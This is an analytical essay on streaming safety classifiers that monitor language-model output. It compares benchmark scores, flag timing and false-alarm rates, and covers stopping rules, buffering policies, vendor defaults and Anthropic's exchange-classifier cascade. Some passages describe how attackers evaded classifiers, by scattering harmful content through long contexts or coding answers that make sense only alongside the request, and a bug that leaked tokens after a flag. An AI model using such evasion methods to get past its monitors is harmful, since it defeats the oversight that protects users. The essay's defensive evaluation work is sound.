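The streaming version scores around two points lower on average than the full-text version, according to the developers. That average includes tests on users' requests, which both versions receive in full. On answers alone, the gap averages about 2.6 points and ranges from 1.8 to 3.6. The streaming version also scores slightly lower on requests, so missing text can't explain the whole gap. Some of it probably comes from a difference in design, since the full-text version writes out its verdict as a language model would, while the streaming version uses a small classification layer.

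These averages are also a best case. Both versions can treat "controversial" text as harmful (the strict setting) or harmless (the loose one), and the averages use whichever setting did better on each test set, but an operator has to pick one. Kavumba and colleagues report that with the strict setting on six English test sets, the largest full-text version averages 83.6 and the largest streaming version 80.4. Their own forecasting system, StreamGuard, averaged 81.9 on the same sets with 8 billion parameters, about halfway between the two. With 1 billion parameters, it still reached 80.2.

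Part of the shortfall in a score of 82 comes from disagreement about what counts as harmful, so the score doesn't mean that the classifier is wrong about 18% of answers. Each test set follows its own policy, and a classifier that applied a different policy perfectly would still lose points. StreamGuard scored 89.9 on XSTest but only 69.2 on SafeRLHF, another common test set, and the full-text Qwen3Guard had a similar spread.

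Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Qwen3Guard's developers report an F1 of 70.5 on SafeRLHF for their largest full-text model, but Yu and colleagues report 93.2 for the same model on a test set of the same name. For WildGuard-7B, the figures in the same two papers are 64.2 and 92.3. The two groups presumably used different samples or labels. Each classifier's score differs by more than 20 points between the papers, while the gap between the two classifiers is about six points in the first paper and one point in the second.

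NExT-Guard reads the activations of an existing classifier, and its lead also comes from its score on SafeRLHF. Fang and colleagues report that it averaged 84.3 on three sets of answers, 7.3 points ahead of the next-best streaming classifier. On SafeRLHF, one of the three sets, it scored 88.8, while no other streaming classifier exceeded 63.7. On the other two sets, it averaged about 82, slightly behind the 4-billion-parameter streaming Qwen3Guard at about 84.

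### When the request gives the answer away

The Streaming Content Monitor, a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on word labels, has the highest scores in this literature, with a macro F1 between 95.6 and 97.9 depending on model size. It flagged half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. On average it needed 18% of a harmful answer, or roughly 75 words, since harmful answers in the data are about 415 words long. This average covers only harmful answers, because the monitor has to read a harmless one to the end before clearing it.

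The makeup of the dataset helps explain these results.

| | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 12,677 | 6,091 |
| Harmless request | 160 | 10,154 |

Suppose a program is told only whether each request is harmful. If it labels every answer to a harmful request harmful and every other answer harmless, it would be right on 12,677 + 10,154 of the 29,082 answers, or 78.5%.

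The Streaming Content Monitor does much better than that, so it must be using the answers. The same can't be said with confidence of the full-text classifier that Li and colleagues ran on growing prefixes for comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 whose false alarms rose so sharply. Its results are almost the same as those of the program that ignores the answer:

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Macro F1 |
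|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing from the request | 98.8% | 37.5% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on prefixes | 98.4% | 36.8% | 78.6 |

The matching totals suggest that the classifier, given only the opening words, was responding mainly to the harmful request or to the topic the request set, though they don't prove that the two flagged the same answers.

Once a classifier has recognised a harmful request, it mainly has to determine whether the model complied. In this dataset, harmless answers to harmful requests average 163 words, well under half the length of the harmful ones, and many are probably refusals, which a reader can usually recognise from the first sentence. A classifier could therefore do well on this dataset after processing a small part of each answer, even if it couldn't recognise harm that develops gradually.

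Only 160 harmful answers in the dataset follow an innocent request. Li and colleagues held out a tenth of the data for testing, so the test set should contain about 16 of these answers. A classifier that missed all 16 would lose little more than one percentage point of recall.

The monitor's advantage disappears on other data. Its largest version had an F1 for harmful answers of 97.2 on its own test set, but averaged 74.5 when Fang and colleagues ran it on their three sets of answers. The largest streaming Qwen3Guard averaged 75.7 on the same three sets.

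The 18% figure also measures distance from the beginning of the answer, not from the onset of harm. In this dataset, harm tends to begin early. The typical harmful answer has 21 sentences. If each had an independent 46% chance of being harmful (the average share of harmful sentences), at least one of the first three would be harmful in 84% of answers. A flag at 18% comes in the fourth sentence, when the user may already have read something harmful.

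### How soon does the first flag come?

The Qwen team built a test that does measure timing from the onset of harm. Annotators marked the first sentence in which each harmful answer became unsafe or controversial. The team dropped the answers on which annotators disagreed and kept 813, plus 569 that include the model's reasoning. All are now in a public test set, QwenGuardTest. In nearly 86% of the 813 answers, Qwen3Guard's first flag fell within the marked sentence.

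Kavumba and colleagues calculated the on-time rates given earlier from the same 813 answers. Under their more lenient rule, a flag is on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, even if it comes before that sentence begins. A flag after that point is late, and an answer with no flag is a miss.

| Classifier | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 0.6 billion, strict | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% |
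| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8 billion, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% |
| StreamGuard, 8 billion | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

The two largest models differed by about 24 missed answers. All four classifiers missed at least about twice as many answers as they flagged late. A classifier that hadn't flagged an answer by the end of the marked sentence usually never did, even with more text.

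The test has a serious weakness, which Kavumba and colleagues mention in a footnote. In 91% of the answers, the marked sentence is the first one. A program that immediately flagged every answer would be on time in all 813 cases. Under the Qwen team's stricter rule, it would still score 91%, better than Qwen3Guard.

All 813 answers are harmful, so false alarms are impossible and a program that flagged everything would not be penalised. Precision is therefore always 100%, and the F1 of 97.5 that Kavumba and colleagues report for StreamGuard on this set adds no information beyond its recall of 95.1%. Only about 73 answers have a harmless first sentence, so a classifier could miss all of them and still be on time in 91% of cases.

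Kavumba and colleagues checked for false alarms on the harmless answers in XSTest, many of which share vocabulary with harmful ones. The largest StreamGuard flagged 4.5% of them and the largest streaming Qwen3Guard 4.6%, so StreamGuard's better timing at that size didn't come from flagging everything. At the middle sizes, StreamGuard flagged 6.0% and Qwen3Guard 4.9%, so some of StreamGuard's timing advantage there may come from flagging more readily.

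Reasoning text is harder to classify. The Qwen team describes it as informal and unstructured, and Qwen3Guard detected harm "within the first 128 tokens" in about 66.8% of the 569 answers that include it. The wording is unclear about whether the 128 tokens are counted from the onset of harm or from the start of the text. If they are counted from the onset, then in the remaining third of cases the classifier either flagged the harm more than 128 tokens late, which is over two and a half seconds at 50 tokens a second, or never flagged it. If they are counted from the start of the text, some of the remaining third may have contained no harm by that point.

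Little of the delay comes from computation. The streaming classifiers that Kavumba and colleagues tested took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. Even the slowest took slightly less time than Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, takes to generate a token. The classifiers are late because they haven't yet detected the harm, and faster hardware wouldn't change that.

### Flags that come before the harm

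Counting every early flag as on time makes sense for a forecasting system, which is meant to flag an answer before the harm appears. For a boundary detector such as the streaming Qwen3Guard, flagging text that is still harmless is a mistake, even if the answer turns harmful later.

Fang and colleagues looked for such mistakes in 300 answers. Annotators marked the harmful tokens, and the researchers compared the position of the first one with that of the first token each classifier flagged, both as fractions of the answer's length. The streaming Qwen3Guard and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to flag answers before the harm began. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, with the classifiers reacting to isolated keywords. The distribution of NExT-Guard's flags was closer to that of the true onsets.

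This comparison is weaker than it may appear, because two sets of positions can have the same distribution without matching answer by answer. For example, if harm begins 20% of the way through one answer and 60% of the way through another, a classifier that flagged the first at 60% and the second at 20% would reproduce the distribution exactly, but it would stop the first far too late and the second far too early. Fang and colleagues also chose answers in which the harmful passages were easy to locate, so the result may not extend to harm that builds up over several sentences.

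The early flags suggest that some of the "on time" verdicts on QwenGuardTest, and some of the Streaming Content Monitor's early stops, may be reactions to an alarming topic. When every answer in a test set is harmful, the score doesn't separate such reactions from real detection.

### Harm that begins later

A better test would contain answers that stay harmless for a while before turning harmful, along with harmless answers that begin the same way. The SingProbe benchmark is designed this way, with long safe openings in both kinds of answer. StreamSafe, the dataset that Yu and colleagues built for their classifier SentGuard, partly meets this standard. It includes models' reasoning, in which harm often emerges gradually, and it labels the first harmful sentence in each harmful answer.

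Yu and colleagues cut the text at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark, so each "sentence" is a piece of only about ten tokens. They measured the share of harmful answers that a classifier had flagged by the end of the first, second, fourth and sixth piece. The last column shows the share of harmless answers flagged at any point.

| Classifier | 1 piece | 2 pieces | 4 pieces | 6 pieces | False alarms |
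|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8 billion | 25.7% | 36.9% | 76.2% | 90.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5, instructed to act as a classifier | 19.1% | 31.1% | 67.1% | 88.8% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 48.5% | 61.5% | 86.9% | 93.1% | 45.2% |
| SentGuard | 54.6% | 89.8% | 96.3% | 99.8% | 4.8% |

(SentGuard's false-alarm rate here follows from its average over five test sets.)

Qwen3Guard and GPT-5.5 both more than doubled their detection rate between the second and fourth pieces, so the evidence of harm in many of these answers probably appears about 20 to 40 tokens after the start. That is later than in QwenGuardTest, where harm almost always begins in the first sentence, but it is still early. By the sixth piece, about 60 tokens in, or a tenth of a 600-token answer, most of the classifiers Yu and colleagues tested had flagged nearly 90% of the harmful answers. The results provide little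 information about an answer that turns harmful at token 400.

These percentages also count from the beginning of the answer and ignore the onset labels. If harm begins in the fourth piece, a classifier gets full credit for flagging the second and looks slow if it first flags the fourth. SentGuard also had the advantage of training on other StreamSafe examples, and Yu and colleagues counted its "uncertain" verdicts as flags. Its low false-alarm rate shows that it wasn't flagging indiscriminately, but it is unknown how many of its early flags came before the harm.

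The same question arises with WildGuardTest, an older test set with longer answers. The streaming Qwen3Guard flagged only 67% of the set's harmful answers within six pieces. Among all the harmful answers it flagged, the first flag came on average in the 13th piece, about 130 tokens in. SentGuard flagged 94% within six pieces, with the first flag on average in the third. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 4.0% for Qwen3Guard and 4.5% for SentGuard. SentGuard either recognised the same harm about 100 tokens sooner or predicted from the request and the first words that harm would follow. The difference matters to an operator who wants to stop answers only for what they already contain.

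### How much harmful text gets out?

What the user has read by the time a flag is raised matters more to an operator than where the flag falls. Anthropic examined this for an earlier version of its system, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. It ran the system on 10,000 answers from simulated attacks, and the system blocked 96.7% of the attempts. When only the answer classifier had caught an attempt, the researchers cut the answer off at the token where the score first crossed the threshold. A language model then compared each remaining fragment with an answer from a model without safety training, and judged 117 of the fragments already harmful.

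Anthropic reports this as a failure rate of 1.17% of all 10,000 attempts. The request classifier had already blocked many of those, so they never tested the answer classifier's timing. Among the answers that the answer classifier had to stop by itself, the share stopped too late must be higher. With 2,000 such answers, for example, it would be 5.9%. Another 330 attempts got past both classifiers, though some of them may not have produced anything harmful.

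The method suits the kind of harm Anthropic was worried about, which comes from long technical procedures. A fragment of one may be nearly useless, so a classifier can be a sentence or two late without much consequence. An insult or someone's home address does all its harm in the first few words, so a test based on how much information a fragment contains would be too lenient.

A correct and timely flag can also fail to stop the text. When Anthropic invited outside testers to try to defeat a prototype, one seemed to have succeeded completely. The classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a programming error in the surrounding service let testers receive up to 128 more tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after a flag. Replaying recorded answers to a classifier would not reveal such an error, because it lies in the software that carries out the classifier's decision.

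### False alarms among a million answers

The same prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which Anthropic acknowledged was impractical. Later versions refused far less, but the example shows that a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

False-positive rates vary greatly with the test material. Yu and colleagues found that the largest streaming Qwen3Guard flagged 3.8% of the harmless answers in XSTest and 15.3% of those in SafeRLHF. Wang and colleagues used four sets of requests that sound dangerous but aren't, with answers written by GPT-4o. On these, the largest streaming Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 11.4% on average and the smallest 28.4%. Their system, FreoStream, adds a second check to the smallest version. It wrongly blocked 7.2%, or 28.7% with that check turned off.

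Researchers deliberately fill these test sets with difficult cases. Most live traffic consists of things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas, so an operator can expect a much lower false-positive rate. But harmful answers are so rare that even a very low rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a service produces a million answers a day, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. Each day the classifier would flag about 95 harmful answers and 500 harmless ones.

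| | Stopped | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless answers | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |

The classifier makes 95 correct stops and about 500 false ones a day, so only 16% of its stops are correct. Perfect recall would add only five correct stops a day, while halving the false-positive rate would prevent about 250 false ones. Correct stops would outnumber false ones only if that rate fell below 0.01%. At StreamGuard's 4.5% false-positive rate on XSTest, the service would wrongly stop about 45,000 answers a day, more than 470 for every harmful one it caught.

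The public test sets are too small to show whether a classifier is good enough for such a service. StreamSafe's test set contains 683 harmless answers. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would flag 0.3 of them on average, so it would usually flag none. But a classifier that flags none could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.4% (at 95% confidence), or some 4,400 false stops a day in the example. An operator can measure the rate far more precisely by running the classifier silently on live traffic and reviewing what it flags.

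Recall is much harder to measure that way. The classifier missed five harmful answers among the more than 999,000 it released, so a reviewer reading released answers at random would have to read about 200,000 to find one. Operators therefore have to estimate recall from collections of known harmful answers. In the largest public timing test, nine out of ten harmful answers are harmful from the first sentence.

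## How should scores become a decision to stop or release?

The software around a classifier has to decide when to stop an answer and how much of it to show in the meantime, and each choice affects the other. For example, if the software waits for a second alarming token before stopping, it will show the user both tokens if it releases each one immediately, but it can avoid showing either if it holds back the latest ten.

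### Stopping rules

The simplest rule stops the answer at the first score above a threshold. If the score is a well-calibrated probability of harm, the operator can derive the threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose wrongly stopping an answer counts as a loss of 1 and releasing harmful text counts as a loss of 20. At a probability p, releasing has an expected loss of 20p and stopping has an expected loss of 1 − p, so stopping is better once p exceeds 1/21, or about 0.05. Most scores are not calibrated to live traffic, so operators usually choose the threshold by measuring false alarms.

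Stopping at the first flag adds no delay, but one mistaken flag then ends a harmless answer, and a long answer has hundreds of tokens that could be wrongly flagged. Alibaba's streaming classifier therefore requires two flagged tokens in a row, a rule the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls debouncing. Kavumba and colleagues adopted the same rule for StreamGuard. The rule adds one token of delay, or 20 milliseconds at 50 tokens a second.

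The Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens, adjacent or not. To compare the three rules, suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 500 harmless tokens, at random. The table shows the share of harmless answers that each rule would stop.

| Rule | 600-token answers | 3,000-token answers | Delay after the first correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 70% | 99.8% | None |
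| Two flags in a row | 0.2% | 1.2% | At least 1 token |
| Four flags in total | 3.4% | 85% | At least 3 tokens |

A running total of flags that never resets works badly for long answers, because stray flags keep adding up. Requiring two flags in a row looks far better, but only because the example assumes that errors are independent, whereas real errors tend to cluster.

The best rule also depends on the classifier's training labels. Qwen3Guard's labels mark every token after the onset of harm as harmful, so correct flags should come in unbroken runs. The Streaming Content Monitor's labels skip words such as "of" and "the", even in harmful sentences. Those words would interrupt a run, so counting the total number of flags suits this classifier better.

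As Li and colleagues raised k, precision rose from about 84% to about 98%, while recall fell from about 99% to about 91%. Given the mix of answers in their data, the false-positive rate must have fallen from about 15% to about 1.5%. Some harmful answers never produce enough flags, especially if the only harm is a single insult.

Li and colleagues used k = 4 for their main results, where the largest version had a recall of 97.2% and a false-positive rate of 2.3%. Raising k to its highest value would lower recall by about six points and the false-positive rate by less than one point. That looks like a poor tradeoff on a test set where almost half the answers are harmful, but among a million answers with only 100 harmful ones, it would prevent about 8,000 wrong stops and miss about six more harmful answers. They suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service.

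### Release policies

The comparison of the main release policies below assumes that a model writes a 600-token answer at 50 tokens a second and that the checks take no time.

| Policy | First text appears after | What the user sees before a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate display, with a check at every token | 0.02 seconds | Everything up to the flag |
| Sentence by sentence, in 10-token pieces | 0.2 seconds | Only the pieces that passed |
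| Fixed buffer of 200 tokens | 4 seconds | Only text that has left the buffer |
| Complete answer | 12 seconds | Nothing |
| Display, then withdrawal after a full check | 0.02 seconds | The whole answer |

A fixed buffer can work in two ways. In the first, the software collects 200 tokens, checks them and releases them together, so the text appears in blocks after 4, 8 and 12 seconds. The delay falls from four seconds for the first token in each block to almost none for the last.

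In the second, the display stays 200 tokens behind the model. Text starts to appear after four seconds and then flows steadily, and the last 200 tokens appear together when the answer is complete. Except for tokens near the end, the classifier has 200 tokens of later context for each token before the user sees it. If an answer claims that NASA filmed the Moon landings in a studio and corrects the claim two sentences later, the classifier can read the correction before the software releases the claim. With blocks, the claim might fall at the end of one block and the correction at the start of the next.

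Holding text back also lets the software replace it. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team tested this with a framework called CARE, which keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer. When the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flags the output, the software discards the buffered text and has the model reflect on the problem and try again, up to five times. In tests with 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger Qwen model, and ratings of answer quality also rose.

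Rewriting added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. When the model also wrote out its reasoning, the wait was 101 tokens and the share of safe answers reached only 72%. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer harmful requests, so its average wait should be much shorter. A false alarm also does less damage under this policy, since the user still gets an answer.

Withdrawing text after displaying it gives the fastest display and lets the classifier read everything before it judges, but by then the user may have read it all. Deleting the text can still keep it out of the saved conversation, so that anyone who opens the conversation later won't see it. Deletion is not automatic for developers who receive the text through an online service. NVIDIA's toolkit, for example, ends a blocked stream with an error message, and the developer's program has to remove the text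 already on the screen.

### SentGuard

SentGuard, which Yu and colleagues published in June 2026, releases text sentence by sentence. Its "sentences" are short pieces cut at punctuation marks, averaging about ten tokens.

The system holds each new piece in a waiting buffer. Once the piece is complete, the classifier reads the user's request and the whole answer so far while the model writes the next piece. If the text passes, the software displays the piece. Otherwise, it stops the model, and the user never sees that piece. At 50 tokens a second, the first piece is complete after 0.2 seconds and, with a 36-millisecond check, appears after about 0.24 seconds.

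The classifier's verdict can be "safe", "unsafe" or "uncertain". The classifier writes the verdict before its reasons, so the software can act without waiting for them. An operator can choose to stop or keep watching when the verdict is "uncertain". Yu and colleagues mostly tested stopping, the stricter option.

#### Training on growing prefixes

SentGuard starts from a general language model with 4 billion parameters. It is first trained to judge complete answers, then trained on a mixture of complete answers and prefixes. The prefixes come from answers in which annotations mark the first harmful sentence.

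Suppose the 600-token poaching answer is split into ten-token pieces, so that its harmless 60-token opening fills the first six. The answer would supply two prefixes labelled safe, one ending after the sixth piece and one ending at a random earlier point. It would also supply four examples labelled unsafe: the prefixes ending after the seventh, eighth and ninth pieces, and the complete answer. A harmless answer would supply only two examples, a prefix ending somewhere in the first six pieces and the complete answer.

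This teaches the classifier to change its verdict soon after the harm begins, but the classifier never trains on a prefix from the middle of a long harmless answer. The answers in the researchers' timing tests average only 16 pieces, so those tests show little about how it handles such prefixes.

Adding prefixes to training that had used only complete answers raised the share of harmful answers flagged within two pieces from 61% to 89% on WildGuardTest and from 67% to 90% on StreamSafe. Yu and colleagues conclude that the gain is more than a shift in the threshold, but they don't report false alarms for the version without prefixes, so part of the gain could come from flagging more readily. The size of the underlying model hardly mattered on StreamSafe, where versions with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters all flagged between 89.5% and 90% of harmful answers within two pieces.

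#### Results

These are averages over the five test sets that Yu and colleagues used.

| Classifier | Harmful answers flagged within two pieces | Harmless answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard full-text, 8 billion | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8 billion | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, instructed to act as a classifier | 66.3% | 17.8% |

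SentGuard raises fewer false alarms than the streaming Qwen3Guard, mostly because of its results on StreamSafe, which also supplied its training examples. On the other four sets, SentGuard's false alarm rate averages 8.1% and Qwen3Guard's 8.5%, and Qwen3Guard does slightly better on two. SentGuard's lead in early detection holds up better without StreamSafe. It still flags 91% within two pieces, compared with 78% for Qwen3Guard, although some of these flags may come before any harm has appeared.

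The punctuation rule makes no exception for decimals or web addresses, so it ends a piece at the decimal point in "3.5". It also recognises only English and Chinese punctuation. At 50 tokens a second, a 300-token list without these marks would stay hidden for six seconds. In Thai, which uses little punctuation, an entire answer might count as one piece. An operator could prevent these long pieces by setting a maximum length.

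### The cost of checking

With immediate display, a slow classifier lets more text through. Kavumba and colleagues estimate the number of tokens shown while a decision to stop is still on its way as

max(0, ⌈r ÷ g⌉ − 1),

where r is the time the classifier takes per decision, g is the time the model takes per token, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If r is 25 milliseconds and g is 10, two more tokens reach the user.

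StreamGuard takes 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, while Llama 3 8B takes 9.8 per token and the 70-billion-parameter version takes 99.2, so the formula gives zero extra tokens in every case. But these are averages, and the largest StreamGuard is only 3% faster than the smaller Llama, so a brief slowdown could let a token through. Under the two-flag rule, the user always sees the first flagged token.

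A full-text classifier has a different problem, because it has to reread the growing answer at every check. Suppose it checks an answer of n tokens every 32 tokens. The first check reads 32 tokens, the second 64, and so on for n ÷ 32 checks. The total is

32 × (1 + 2 + … + n/32) = n(n + 32) ÷ 64.

For long answers this is close to n² ÷ 64, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of tokens the classifier must read, from 6,720 for a 640-token answer to 26,240 for a 1,280-token answer. Each check also has to include the user's request. When the Qwen team simulated this arrangement, the full-text Qwen3Guard fell further behind as answers grew, while the streaming version's processing time rose almost in proportion to length. The simulation resubmitted all the text at each check, but a service can avoid much of this repeated work by storing the classifier's intermediate results for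 text it has already read.

SentGuard also rereads the answer, and does so more often. For a 160-token answer split into 16 equal pieces, it reads 1,360 tokens in total. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying answers that averaged this length, at 36 milliseconds per check. If the model paused for every check, the answer would finish 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds late. Because the checks run while the model writes, only the last one adds delay, so the answer finishes 36 milliseconds late, the same as with a single check at the end.

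The overlap works as long as the model takes at least 36 milliseconds to write the next piece. With ten-token pieces, that holds up to about 280 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the estimated delay rises to about a tenth of a second. Longer answers could cause delays at lower speeds, since each check must process more text.

Checking less often can save computation even with the rereading. At 6 milliseconds per token, the 3-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard would take about 0.96 seconds to process a 160-token answer. SentGuard, which is slightly larger, takes 0.58 seconds. This comparison is rough because the two measurements may come from different hardware. On longer answers, rereading would reduce or reverse SentGuard's advantage.

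Stopping harmful answers early also saves computation, but too little to matter. On StreamSafe, SentGuard saved an average of 164 tokens per harmful answer. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the average saving across all answers is less than 0.02 tokens.

### Defaults in deployed products

By default, NVIDIA's toolkit shows each 200-token chunk before checking it, while Amazon's service checks first. According to the documentation, NVIDIA's software fills a 200-token buffer whether it shows text before or after the check, so text does not appear at once even with the setting named "stream_first". At 50 tokens a second, filling the buffer would take four seconds. Showing the text before the check saves only the time the check takes, but the user may see up to 200 tokens of harmful text.

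NVIDIA's documentation also gives a low-latency example with 50-token chunks, which would reduce the wait to one second. Its safety-first example checks 300-token chunks before releasing them, which would raise the wait to six seconds.

AWS says that checking text before releasing it adds some delay but improves accuracy. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), a draft reference page for its European cloud, gives a default interval of 50 characters for agents. That is roughly 12 tokens of English, close to the length of SentGuard's pieces, and takes about a quarter of a second to generate at 50 tokens a second. Developers can choose a longer interval, which means fewer checks on larger blocks of text.

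Microsoft also buffers text by default and returns it in chunks. Its unbuffered option was once limited to approved customers but is now open to all customers.

### Tokens or sentences?

Researchers disagree about how often a classifier should give a verdict. The Qwen team and Kavumba and colleagues prefer a verdict at every token, because the software can then stop an answer as soon as evidence of harm appears and the classifier never has to reread earlier text. Yu and colleagues argue that verdicts at every token are unstable and cause false alarms, because a single token carries too little meaning, and that they require too many calls to the classifier.

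Their own experiments don't test this directly, because they don't compare the same classifier giving verdicts more and less often. The protocol reveals each answer piece by piece and runs every classifier at the end of each piece, so the comparison with the streaming Qwen3Guard is mainly between two classifiers with different training. WildGuard and the full-text Qwen3Guard had far more false alarms than the streaming Qwen3Guard, even though they too judged the text at punctuation marks. Waiting for the end of a phrase is evidently not always enough to stabilize a classifier that hasn't learned to judge unfinished answers.

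The evidence is better for a short delay, of less than a typical sentence. In the parsing experiments, waiting for one or two more words removed many premature labels, and Anthropic's probe works best when it averages scores over about 16 tokens.

Token-level verdicts also save little time. In the Qwen team's timing test, the first flag usually fell within the first harmful sentence, so waiting for that sentence to end would typically add a fraction of a second. If the software displays text immediately, that delay can mean the user reads all of a threat instead of half. If it holds each sentence until the sentence passes, the user sees none of the threat, whether the verdicts come per token or per sentence.

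An operator can also combine the two approaches. A token-level classifier can process a ten-token piece in one pass and score each token, and the software can then release or block the whole piece. The user waits about a quarter of a second for the first words, and the classifier doesn't reread earlier text. Under a rule such as two flags in a row, the user sees none of the piece if both flags fall within it. If the first flag falls on the last token, the software can hold the piece until the next token arrives.

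## What does a check miss when it sees only part of the exchange?

A passage that is harmless by itself can be harmful when combined with text the check never received, such as an earlier part of the same answer or the request that prompted it.

### Two statements in different windows

Suppose a hospital's assistant may name a patient, as in an appointment letter, or describe a diagnosis, as in an anonymous case study, but must never do both in one answer. If the name appears at token 100 and the diagnosis at token 400, none of the 250-token windows in NVIDIA's default settings contains both.

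A better classifier can't fix this if it still judges each window separately. Suppose two permitted answers and a forbidden one are identical except that one permitted answer contains only the name, the other contains only the diagnosis, and the forbidden answer contains both. Every window of the forbidden answer also occurs in one of the permitted answers, so the classifier can block the forbidden answer only by blocking a permitted one too.

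More overlap between windows helps only up to a point. The table uses 250-token windows and measures the span from the first token of one statement to the last token of the other.

| A new window starts every | Overlap | Spans that always fit in one window | Spans that never fit | Times the classifier reads each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 0 | 1 token | over 250 tokens | 1 |
| 200 tokens | 50 | up to 51 tokens | over 250 tokens | 1.25 |
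| 50 tokens | 200 | up to 201 tokens | over 250 tokens | 5 |
| 1 token | 249 | up to 250 tokens | over 250 tokens | 250 |

Whether a span of intermediate length fits in one window depends on where it falls. With an overlap of 50 tokens, a 150-token span fits at about half of all positions. Overlap mainly helps by keeping short phrases from being cut in two. A longer window fits longer spans, but a 1,000-token window still misses a pair of statements that spans 1,001 tokens.

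### What a memory can add

Computer scientists classify rules by the information a program needs about a text to apply them. A check that judges each window separately can enforce a list of forbidden stretches, such as banned phrases. A rule is locally testable if, for some fixed length k, a program can apply it using only the first k tokens, the last k tokens, and the set of k-token stretches that occur in between.

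If names and diagnoses come from fixed lists, the hospital's rule is locally testable, because the set of stretches shows whether the text contains both a name and a diagnosis. But the program has to keep a record as it moves through the text. Two yes-or-no entries are enough, one for whether a name has appeared and one for whether a diagnosis has. With that record, the program can enforce the rule however far apart the name and diagnosis are, even with very short windows.

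Suppose the hospital permits a diagnosis followed by a name but not a name followed by a diagnosis. Two long answers with the items in opposite orders can contain the same short stretches, so this rule isn't locally testable for any k. A program can still enforce it by recording whether a name has appeared and stopping at the next diagnosis, much as Schneider's monitor recorded whether a program had read a file. Some rules can't be enforced with any fixed amount of memory. A program that checks whether brackets match has to count the open ones, and that number has no upper limit if the text can be any length.

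It is hard to know what to record from ordinary language. The hospital can list its two kinds of item in advance, but a policy against dangerous advice has no such list. A remark about a cleaning product may matter only because of a sentence that comes 2,000 tokens later. In a learned memory, such as the running summary in Kelp, training determines what is kept, and a detail that seemed unimportant when it appeared can be lost.

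### An answer without its request

The reply "Double the amount and stir it in slowly" is harmless if the user asked how to thicken a soup, but not if they asked how to poison one.

The arithmetic is the same as for a shared prefix. If 1,000 requests lead to this same answer and 10 of them make it harmful, the best a classifier can do without seeing the requests is to pass all 1,000 and miss the 10 harmful cases. Waiting for the complete answer removes the error caused by a shared prefix but not this one.

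Adding a separate classifier for requests doesn't always help. One classifier then sees only the request and the other only the answer, so a harmful exchange can pass both checks if each half looks harmless by itself.

Anthropic's first generation of classifiers checked requests and answers separately, and in January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues reported two weaknesses. Attackers had scattered harmful content through a long, mostly harmless context, where the request classifier didn't recognise it. They had also led the model to give answers whose meaning was sometimes clear only alongside the request, which got past the classifier that read only answers.

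Such disguises tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. The researchers were more worried by the difference between those two figures than reassured by the drop, because the difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability less. Neither attack used answers that depend on the request, so the experiment doesn't show how much that kind of disguise reduces capability.

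### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic replaced the request classifier with an exchange classifier, which first checks the request alone. As the model writes, the classifier checks the answer in small batches of tokens, each time together with the request. Stored intermediate results keep the compute needed for these repeated checks manageable.

Cunningham and colleagues expected this to help against both weaknesses. Someone who wants a coded answer has to define the code somewhere, and a classifier that reads the request can often find it. Scattered content often becomes recognisable once the model starts to respond, because the answer brings the pieces together.

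The exchange classifier needed no special training. The researchers ran their existing request classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on whole exchanges. The older system had used an even smaller model on the answers, so the new one took about 50% more computation. Comparing the two systems therefore doesn't isolate the effect of classifying the request and answer together, because the answer also went to a larger classifier.

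### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, the researchers built a two-stage cascade. A lightweight classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which makes the decision. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user.

In the first version, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the strong one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the strong classifier on everything cost 100 units, the cascade would spend about 33 on the first stage and 10 on the second, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier, but most of that saving came from newer models and better engineering. The updated strong classifier would have been three times cheaper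 even without a cascade.

Since the first stage used most of the computation, the production version replaced it with the linear probe described earlier. The model's activations reflect the request as well as the answer, so the probe can judge the whole exchange. In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, fewer than one in 100 of those that reached the second stage. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

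For an exchange that reaches the second stage, the final logit is a weighted average:

z = 0.55 × (probe's logit) + 0.45 × (classifier's logit).

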